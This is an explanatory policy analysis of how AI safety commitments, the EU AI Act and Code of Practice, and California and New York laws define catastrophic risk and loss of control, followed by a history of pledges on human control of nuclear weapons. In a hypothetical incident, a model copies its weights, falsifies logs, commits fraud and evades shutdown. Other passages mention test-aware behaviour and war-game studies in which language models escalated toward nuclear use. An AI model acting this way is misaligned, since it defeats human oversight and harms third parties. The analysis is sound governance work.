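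In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertakes to publish a safety framework and to assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It promises to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below these thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguard can do so. An accompanying note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, a condition the ministers had not set for themselves.

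This went further than the Ministerial Statement, but the companies set the thresholds themselves, taking advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". No regulator approves the frameworks, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty beyond bad publicity. Three developers had already published such frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, and the summit extended their practice to other companies.

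*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes the first version of Anthropic's framework, which borrowed its levels loosely from the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Anthropic tested a model each time the computing used in training had grown fourfold. A model reached level 3 if it posed substantial CBRN risks or showed early signs of autonomous replication, and Anthropic then had to apply stricter safeguards before going further. Ministers described the same two severe risks in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, eight months after Anthropic published its framework.

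Companies can also change their thresholds. In October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit, Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a threshold that automatically required stricter safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing. The Seoul commitments allow such changes as long as the company publicly explains its reasons. The change may reflect a better understanding of the danger, since the original test was crude, but it also shows how little the commitments constrained companies, because no government had to agree to it.

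### The AI Act's borrowed wording

EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, five weeks after Bletchley. They had begun with rules for products such as medical software and added duties for general-purpose models late in the process, after ChatGPT became popular. The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines this as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU's market. The impact may come from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and the risk must be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

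The definition names no scenario, but the recitals do. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, "international approaches" have identified a need to watch for risks from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase about control matches the Bletchley Declaration word for word. Legislators went beyond Bletchley by listing hacking, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, and CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". Much of this resembles Biden's executive order, which included a clause about lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts and required test results on self-replication.

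So the EU gave other governments as its source, and neither the declaration nor the order had cited any evidence. The recital may still be right, but the appearance of the same claim in three official texts within a few months doesn't amount to three separate findings. The recital also lists major accidents, disinformation and discrimination, and ranks none of these dangers above the others.

The duties depend on computing power. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice the European threshold but well below the American one. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, though it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below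 the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new legislative process.

### Four named risks in the Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published in July, explains what "assess and mitigate" means in practice for companies. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting. Signing the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their legal duties. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show this in some other way, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement available from the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

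Every signatory must examine four risks, whatever else it finds:

- *CBRN.* Significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors who want to make or use such weapons, or significantly increasing the harm they could do.
- *Loss of control.* People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- *Cyber offence.* Making large and sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including on critical infrastructure.
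- *Harmful manipulation.* Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code's definition of loss of control is narrower than Bletchley's "issues of control", because it leaves out a disobedient chatbot that its operator can still correct or turn off. The Code also lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. Most of these come from the theoretical literature that British officials had summarised in October 2023. In CBRN, "nuclear" refers to help with making or using weapons. The Act does not cover military uses, so it would not apply to a government that put AI into its own nuclear command system.

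For each of the four risks, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen and estimates its probability and severity. It then defines risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company estimates when it expects to reach that tier. It adds a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model, and it may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, receives the unredacted framework and a report on each model before release. Signatories must also review the framework at least once a year.

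No earlier official text had required anyone to state how likely a catastrophe scenario was. The requirement is weak, because a company can meet it with an answer such as "unlikely". But the company has to commit to that answer in a document that a regulator will read, and the signatories of the extinction statement did not have to do that.

The choice of these four risks was contested. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic works and found thirteen kinds of systemic risk. These included control, security and warfare, along with discrimination, environmental damage, inequality and the concentration of power. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the Code included violations of fundamental rights in the core list, but the third draft moved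 them to a category that companies need to address only if they find such a risk. The drafters argued that the developer of a general model can't foresee every use, and that the businesses applying it are better placed to protect people's rights. This is a fair point about biased recruitment software, for example, but it also applies to manipulation, which stayed on the list.

METR, whose evaluators had supplied the phrase used in Seoul, published a template *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for companies to adapt. It is built around the same four categories.

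The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

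### California counts casualties

American states instead defined catastrophe by its size. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from an AI system acting with little human oversight, or other harms of similar gravity. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

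Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Biden's order had tried to address this problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models.

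Newsom sought advice from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, who briefed the Security Council that December. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They also noted that evidence on CBRN weapons and loss of control had grown since their March draft. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that advice. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and most of its liability provisions, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing the earlier bill, and it took effect in January 2026.

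SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The harm must also come from one of these causes:

- the model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
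- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded information that anyone could find in a similar form without an AI model. This made uplift part of the legal test, although the word does not appear in it.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state defines catastrophe, but each company decides which abilities would lead to one. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

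New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and it forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

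### One incident under three texts

Suppose a large company sells a frontier model in Europe and California and lets the model run some of the company's research computers. One night the model copies its weights to a rented server and alters the company's logs to hide the transfer. It pays for the server with $40,000 it obtained by defrauding small businesses. When the hosting firm closes the account, the model moves its copy elsewhere. Engineers find the copy after nine days and shut it down, and nobody is hurt.

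The Seoul statement describes this incident almost exactly. The model deceived its operators, replicated without approval and adapted when it met an obstacle, and ministers had recognised that a model able to do this could pose severe risks. Under the statement, however, no government has to act and the company has no duty to inform a government. If the company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the consequences depend on whether its own framework treats self-copying as a threshold.

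Under the EU's Code, the incident is a loss of control because the company could not shut down a running copy of its model for nine days. Under the Code's reporting rules, a model's theft of its own weights is a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report to the AI Office within five days. The company also has reasonable grounds to doubt its safeguards, so it must reassess its framework without waiting for the annual review. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or improve its protection before continuing.

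The result in California is less obvious. The incident involves two of the causes listed in SB 53, since the model evaded its developer's control and committed theft without supervision. But the $40,000 loss is far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The law also makes developers report some lesser incidents. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury, so only the model's tampering with the logs might require a report. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to defeat its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception demonstrates a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The company's lawyers could argue that a model capable only of petty fraud poses no danger to 50 people. The attorney general could reply that a model that hides its actions from its developer might do much worse with better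 opportunities. Whether the public authorities hear of the incident depends on which argument the company accepts in the first two weeks.

If the copied model disables a hospital's computers and one patient dies, California's law then requires a report because a loss of control has caused a death. Nobody has to predict a larger disaster. The death doesn't affect the Seoul description, because ministers were concerned with what a model can do, not how many people it has harmed.

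Suppose instead that a man with no training uses the model to make a toxic gas, and 60 people are seriously injured. All three texts may apply, depending on how much the model helped. The Seoul ministers' statement uses the word "meaningfully", the Code uses "significantly", and the Californian law uses "expert-level" and excludes public information. A court would have to decide what the man could have done with a search engine, which the uplift studies struggled to establish. If only 50 people were injured and the damage was modest, the event would not meet California's definition.

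### Arbitrary numbers and uncertain measurements

Definitions of catastrophe vary widely, and Kasirzadeh objects that nobody has properly justified the numbers, such as a threshold of 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. A company could argue for a higher figure to place its model in a less strictly regulated class.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, version 1.0, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
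| SB 1047, 2024, vetoed | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

No legislature has published a calculation showing why the threshold should be 50 rather than 40 or 500. But laws often draw such lines, as with speed limits and the age of majority, and a line can be useful without being uniquely correct. It matters more whether the threshold suits the consequences of crossing it. Anthropic's figures described disasters that would justify stopping work on a model, while California's trigger publication and reporting requirements that cost a large company little, so a low threshold is easier to defend there. The drawback is that "catastrophic" now covers everything from a bad train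 crash to Chin's several million deaths, and politicians who cite one of these laws as evidence of the larger danger will mislead their listeners.

A more serious limitation of a casualty figure is that it can only be checked after people have died. To prevent the harm, a company needs a threshold for the model's abilities, and it has to show that those abilities would lead to the harm. Experts who met at the Paris summit in February 2025 found this step difficult. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares AI with aviation, where American regulators require that the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work with that number because they have decades of data on part failures. Developers of frontier AI have few past incidents to study, and people use their product for almost anything. Some participants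 replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators first discussed thresholds. That precedent is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that the first figures will be reliable.

The evidence also differs between the two risks named in Seoul. For one, researchers can compare novices who have a model with novices who don't, though imperfectly. For loss of control, they have no equivalent experiment and no shared definition. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* observes that SB 53, the EU's Code and several company policies all use the term, but that policymakers lack an "actionable, shared understanding" of it. SB 53 requires reporting of a loss of control that injures someone but doesn't define the phrase. The EU's definition is better, but a test of whether people could reliably shut a model down has to account for models that behave differently when they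 recognise the test, an ability the Code lists among the sources of systemic risk.

Kasirzadeh raises two further problems, which the laws have handled unevenly. The first is that Anthropic's definition covered only devastation "directly caused" by a model, which would exclude cases where the model was one cause among several. California's phrase "materially contribute" is broader and largely fixes this. The second is harm from many models acting together, each harmless by itself. A law that counts the victims of a single incident will not cover damage that builds up across thousands of small ones, which is roughly how a gradual loss of control would proceed.

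*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that EU legislators didn't know what general-purpose models might do, so they made the unknown a legal category called "systemic risk", used computing power as a stand-in for it and left companies to decide what it contained. A model either has systemic risk or doesn't, although the rest of the Act grades its duties by the level of danger. Carey finished this argument before the Code could show its effect. The Code weakens one part of it, because companies can no longer decide that loss of control isn't worth examining. They can still decide where the risk tiers lie, so they have nearly as much freedom over the standard as Carey feared.

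Defenders of thresholds reply that a crude threshold can be revised, and that outsiders can audit how companies apply it. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure, and California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update its definitions. Companies are already revising their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions all dated between April and September 2025. Frequent revision keeps a threshold in line with the technology, but the companies do most of the revising, and a company under commercial pressure may conclude that the evidence supports a looser rule.

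An auditor in Illinois will be able to establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded the results honestly and applied its safeguards on time. Until 2028, the state has to rely on the company's own account for most of this. The auditor will have much more trouble judging whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model, because evaluators are still developing the science needed to answer that question. Revision and auditing therefore respond well to the criticism that the numbers are arbitrary, but only partly to the criticism that nobody can measure what they stand for. In the meantime, California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold has moved.

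## Human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2026

The EU's AI Act does not cover military uses and California's SB 53 regulates companies, so neither law applies to a government that puts AI into its own nuclear forces. Governments have dealt with that scenario through pledges. Since 2022 the United States, Britain, France, Pakistan and China have each accepted some version of the statement that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly has demanded it. Some versions cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover earlier steps, such as detecting an attack and advising a president, where AI has more obvious uses.

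### From a false alarm to a launch

The scenario usually begins with a false warning, and several occurred during the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made the displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. Stanislav Petrov, who judged that alarm false, later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than the five missiles shown, and that ground radar did not confirm them.

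These cases show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, and that people caught the errors by comparing the warnings with other information. None of the failures involved AI, so they don't show that AI would make more mistakes. Good software might have helped in 1983 by flagging that the satellites and the radar disagreed. But an AI system would have the added disadvantage of being trained on simulations, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

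Even an excellent detector gives mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a system detects 99.9 percent of real attacks and has a one in 1,000 chance on any given day of reporting an attack that isn't happening. If the chance of a real attack that day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1 percent probability of being true. During a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be one in 100, the same alarm has about a 91 percent probability of being true. A false alarm is therefore most convincing when leaders are already frightened, though even then about one alarm in eleven would be false. An officer who knows only that the system is "99.9 percent accurate" can't work out how likely an alarm is to be true.

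A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15 minutes. Detection and assessment use up part of that time, which can leave a president with ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear policy, however, describes redundant sensors and says that in "the most plausible scenarios" leaders would have time for full deliberation. American forces can absorb a first attack and still retaliate, so a president doesn't have to launch while enemy missiles are in the air, although the United States keeps the ability to do so. AI might give leaders more time by sorting the data faster, or less if both sides use it to move their forces more quickly.

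People with little time to decide tend to rely on the machine. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter for enemy missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen, although people were supervising the system. Many more people and checks stand between a warning and a nuclear launch, so the comparison is loose, but the shootdowns are evidence against the idea that human supervision is enough.

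AI can also increase the pressure on an opponent to use nuclear weapons without being part of any country's nuclear command system. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe how this could happen. AI improves the guidance of long-range conventional missiles and makes mobile nuclear launchers easier to track. A country that relies on hiding its launchers then has reason to fear losing them early in a war, and its leaders could decide to use them before that happens even if they understood the situation correctly.

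### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 paper by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, was an early test of how language models behave when they play governments. In each simulation, one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from a list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in three starting scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and one with no triggering event.

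All five models escalated to some degree, even in the scenario that began without a triggering event. They tended to build up arms, and their jumps in violence were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, was the most violent. Its stated reason for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." Governments are unlikely to use a base model in such a role, so the milder escalation by the finished models is the more useful finding.

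Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model signaled an action and then chose one, which could be different. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games, but all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply.

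Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a fixed deadline. An AI adviser that looks cautious in a test without time pressure might therefore behave differently when there are only ten minutes to decide.

Both studies have serious limits as evidence about war. Losing has no consequences for a model, and the designers offered nuclear strikes as an option in a setting that resembles a game, where players normally try to win. Neither experiment included groups of people playing through the same crises, so the 95 percent figure is not enough to establish that models are more reckless than humans would have been. Developers have also replaced all the models involved. Above all, the models made the decisions themselves, which every nuclear pledge since 2022 rules out. The studies are useful mainly as a warning about taking advice from models,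 because a model that favours escalation as a player may also favour it as an adviser.

### Three Western powers and the word "informing"

The pledge entered formal diplomacy through the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members hold a review conference about every five years. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. On 29 July 2022, just before that year's conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), in which they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

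The word "informing" extends the promise well beyond the launch order, since early-warning satellites and software that ranks possible responses also inform a decision. The three governments did not define "critical", which weakens the promise. If a program discarded satellite images it had classified as unimportant before any analyst saw them, one government could call that a critical action and another could call it routine filtering.

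In a separate item, the three governments said they had procedures to give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. Neither item mentions AI. The governments called the item on human control "consistent with long-standing policy", so they were not promising to change anything. The conference could not agree on a final document because Russia rejected passages about a nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied in Ukraine.

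The U.S. Department of Defense repeated the idea in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The promise comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launches, which also describes procedures to give the president enough time to decide. The passage again does not mention AI.

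### A clause that disappeared and came back

In February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague, the US State Department applied the principle of human control to AI in a new declaration. The declaration asked all states to accept nearly the same wording on nuclear weapons that the three powers had used the year before. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated this clause as a central part of the declaration.

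On 1 November 2023, the day of the Bletchley Declaration, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 countries had endorsed the military AI declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By November 2024, 58 had endorsed it. The text they endorsed asks for lawful use, testing, training and oversight by senior officials, but it no longer includes the clause or mentions nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report the American explanation that talks with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion".

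The State Department did not say which allies objected or why. One likely reason is the clause's reference to "sovereign decisions" to use nuclear weapons. A government that wants to abolish those weapons may not want to sign a text that treats their use as a normal right of states, even if it agrees that no machine should launch them.

South Korea revived the clause in September 2024 at the next summit in the series, in Seoul. The summit's *Blueprint for Action* uses the wording of the 2022 paper, including "informing". More than 60 countries endorsed it, including four with nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Su and colleagues note that China attended but did not endorse it. American officials had been urging China and Russia since at least May 2024 to make a similar commitment.

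### Biden and Xi in Lima

Two months after the Seoul summit, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people must keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' accounts of the meeting, reprinted in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, use the same English words. According to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), the statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy".

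The Lima wording covers less than the Seoul text that China had declined two months earlier. It omits the word "informing" and any reference to the actions around the decision. Under it, software could detect an attack, judge how certain it was and recommend a response, as long as a person then decided. The American and Chinese accounts both mention closer international cooperation and promoting AI for good, but only the American one mentions that the leaders stressed caution in developing military AI and agreed on the need to address the risks of AI systems.

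In a briefing transcript published by the White House (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the sentence as a response to a long-term risk. He said that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in this area. He called human control a straightforward place to start. When a reporter asked whether China had changed its position since refusing the Seoul text, Sullivan said only that the two countries had not had this agreement at their previous summit and had it now. Another reporter asked whether Donald Trump's incoming team had promised to keep to it, and Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

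### Why rivals could agree

Leaders had little to lose by accepting the principle of human control. A president who lets software launch nuclear weapons gives up the most important power of the office, and no known military plan required it. The Biden administration had already ruled it out for US forces in an October 2024 national security memorandum, which GZERO Media summarises as a ban on using AI to bypass existing launch procedures. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it expects to need very fast decisions less than a country that might launch on warning.

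The scenario also requires less speculation than the others. Officials in 2023 could not say whether an AI system would ever escape human control, and researchers still disagree about how much chatbots help would-be bioterrorists. But false alarms had already happened, governments had investigated them, and officials had rules for preventing accidental war. A general who dismisses talk of superintelligence can still worry about a faulty program in a missile-warning centre. The pledge also did not threaten any company's product or any country's lead in AI.

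None of the pledges cites a false alarm, a study or an estimate of likelihood, and none describes how AI could cause a nuclear war. Leaving this out made agreement easier because a country could accept the commitment for its own reasons. China's reluctance seems to have had little to do with AI. GZERO Media attributes it to months of reported resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Beijing has traditionally said that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals.

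### The General Assembly's demand

There was much less agreement when states without nuclear weapons wrote the text. In October 2025 Mexico brought a draft resolution to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The final version became General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). As quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), its first demand is that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone.

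In November 2025 the committee approved the draft, which called for human control, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that every nuclear-weapon state either voted against it or abstained. These states included the three whose governments had promised human control in 2022.

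Opposition to a UN disarmament resolution is not unusual. The United Nations account of the session records that the committee adopted 63 proposals, only 14 of them without a vote. A better comparison is a broader resolution on military AI, which the same committee approved by 166 to 5 with five abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, but 51 fewer countries supported the nuclear one. Most of the governments that supported only the broader resolution evidently had no objection to the UN discussing military AI, and many were probably allies that rely on American nuclear protection.

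RSIS links the nuclear states' votes to their concern about outside regulation of their weapons, and the resolution's wording gives them further grounds. It uses the word "demands", although the Assembly can't bind its members on such a matter, whereas the 2022 paper described what its three sponsors already did. Both sides wanted human control, but they disagreed over whether the weapons should exist. The 2022 wording accepted nuclear use as a sovereign decision, while the resolution ties human control to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which its preamble calls the only absolute guarantee against their use.

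The resolution's provisions on AI are broader than the Lima sentence because they apply to whole systems as well as to the final decision. Whether they cover early warning depends on how nuclear command, control and communications is defined. Many specialists include missile-warning sensors, but Su and colleagues list early warning as a separate category. A government that adopted the narrower definition could accept the resolution and still automate its early warning.

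The next NPT review conference met in New York in April and May 2026, and the James Martin Center included the resolution in its reference volume for delegates. The treaty is poorly suited to a universal rule because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The review conference also decides by consensus, so any of the five recognised nuclear powers can block a text it voted against in the Assembly.

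| Text | Who accepted it | What people must control | Warning and advice covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | France, the UK and the US | Actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if "critical" |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | US | The same, for the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes, if "critical" |
| US declaration, final text, November 2023 | 58 states within a year | No nuclear clause | No |
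| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | More than 60 states | The same actions as in the 2022 paper | Yes, if "critical" |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | US and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states in favour | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Depends on the definition |

### What nobody can check

Outsiders cannot inspect the software that a nuclear-armed state uses for warning or command, because the state keeps it secret to prevent opponents from learning how to deceive or disable it. Missiles are much easier to count, since satellites can photograph silos and inspectors can visit them. Even if a state allowed an inspection of its software, it could comply with its pledge that day and install a different program the next. None of the pledges requires a state to report what it has automated, even in general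 terms.

An even harder problem is that a system can satisfy the wording of these statements and still be dangerous. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible if an attack killed its leaders. *The Dead Hand*, by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how designers considered a fully automatic version but chose one in which a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision. Those officers would have had to rely almost entirely on the system for information about what was happening above ground. Perimeter would pass the Lima test because a person makes the decision, but it might fail the Seoul test if the system's report counts as an action critical to informing that decision and nobody else had checked it.

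Su and colleagues want governments to stop treating a "human in the loop" as sufficient. They suggest that states decide how much human control they require and set limits on how far, and in what form, AI may be used in nuclear systems. Verifying such limits would be harder than discussing them, but they would at least make states' promises comparable. They could also cover conventional weapons that threaten nuclear launchers, which no current pledge mentions.

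A promise that nobody can verify still gives officers and lawyers inside a government a reason to object to a risky design, and it makes the subject easier to raise with a rival. But it can't reassure that rival in a crisis, when each side most wants to know whether a person on the other side is checking the alarms.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump's administration at first showed little interest in adding to the Lima sentence it had inherited. The United States voted against the General Assembly resolution in late 2025. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reported that neither country joined the declaration of the next military-AI summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. China's delegate there, Li Chijiang, spoke instead about his country's own idea of "human-centered" military AI.

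The two governments made more progress in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. They agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xinhua's summary of the memorandum doesn't mention AI, but the memorandum could do more about false alarms than any statement on human control, because an officer who doubts a warning needs somebody on the other side to call.

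Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview. Bessent described the agreement in three ways, saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

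The broadest of these rules would apply to a drone choosing a single target, and the narrowest only to starting a large attack. All of them would cover a nuclear strike, so Bessent's agreement covers a much wider range of weapons than the Lima sentence, but it requires less of people. In Lima the leaders spoke of human "control" over a decision, while Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", which could mean an officer who approves a list that a program has drawn up.

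The larger difference between the 2024 and 2026 agreements is in the evidence that they exist. In 2024 each government published the same sentence under its own name, whereas in 2026 the evidence was Bessent's interview, and the Reuters report of it mentions no written agreement. In its own account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a principle that Chinese diplomats had repeated in the Security Council since 2023 and that sets no specific rule for armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

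Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things that their officials write down later, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But until both governments publish the same wording, their officials have no text of what was agreed to follow or answer for. The Lima sentence is narrow, but it remains the only statement on military AI and nuclear weapons that both countries have published.

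## Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese diplomats have told the Security Council since 2023 that AI must stay under human control, but they have seldom described how people might lose it. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, did so in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published on 9 September 2024. TC260 writes many of China's technical standards for AI under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The last of the framework's 26 risks is that AI becomes uncontrollable in the future.

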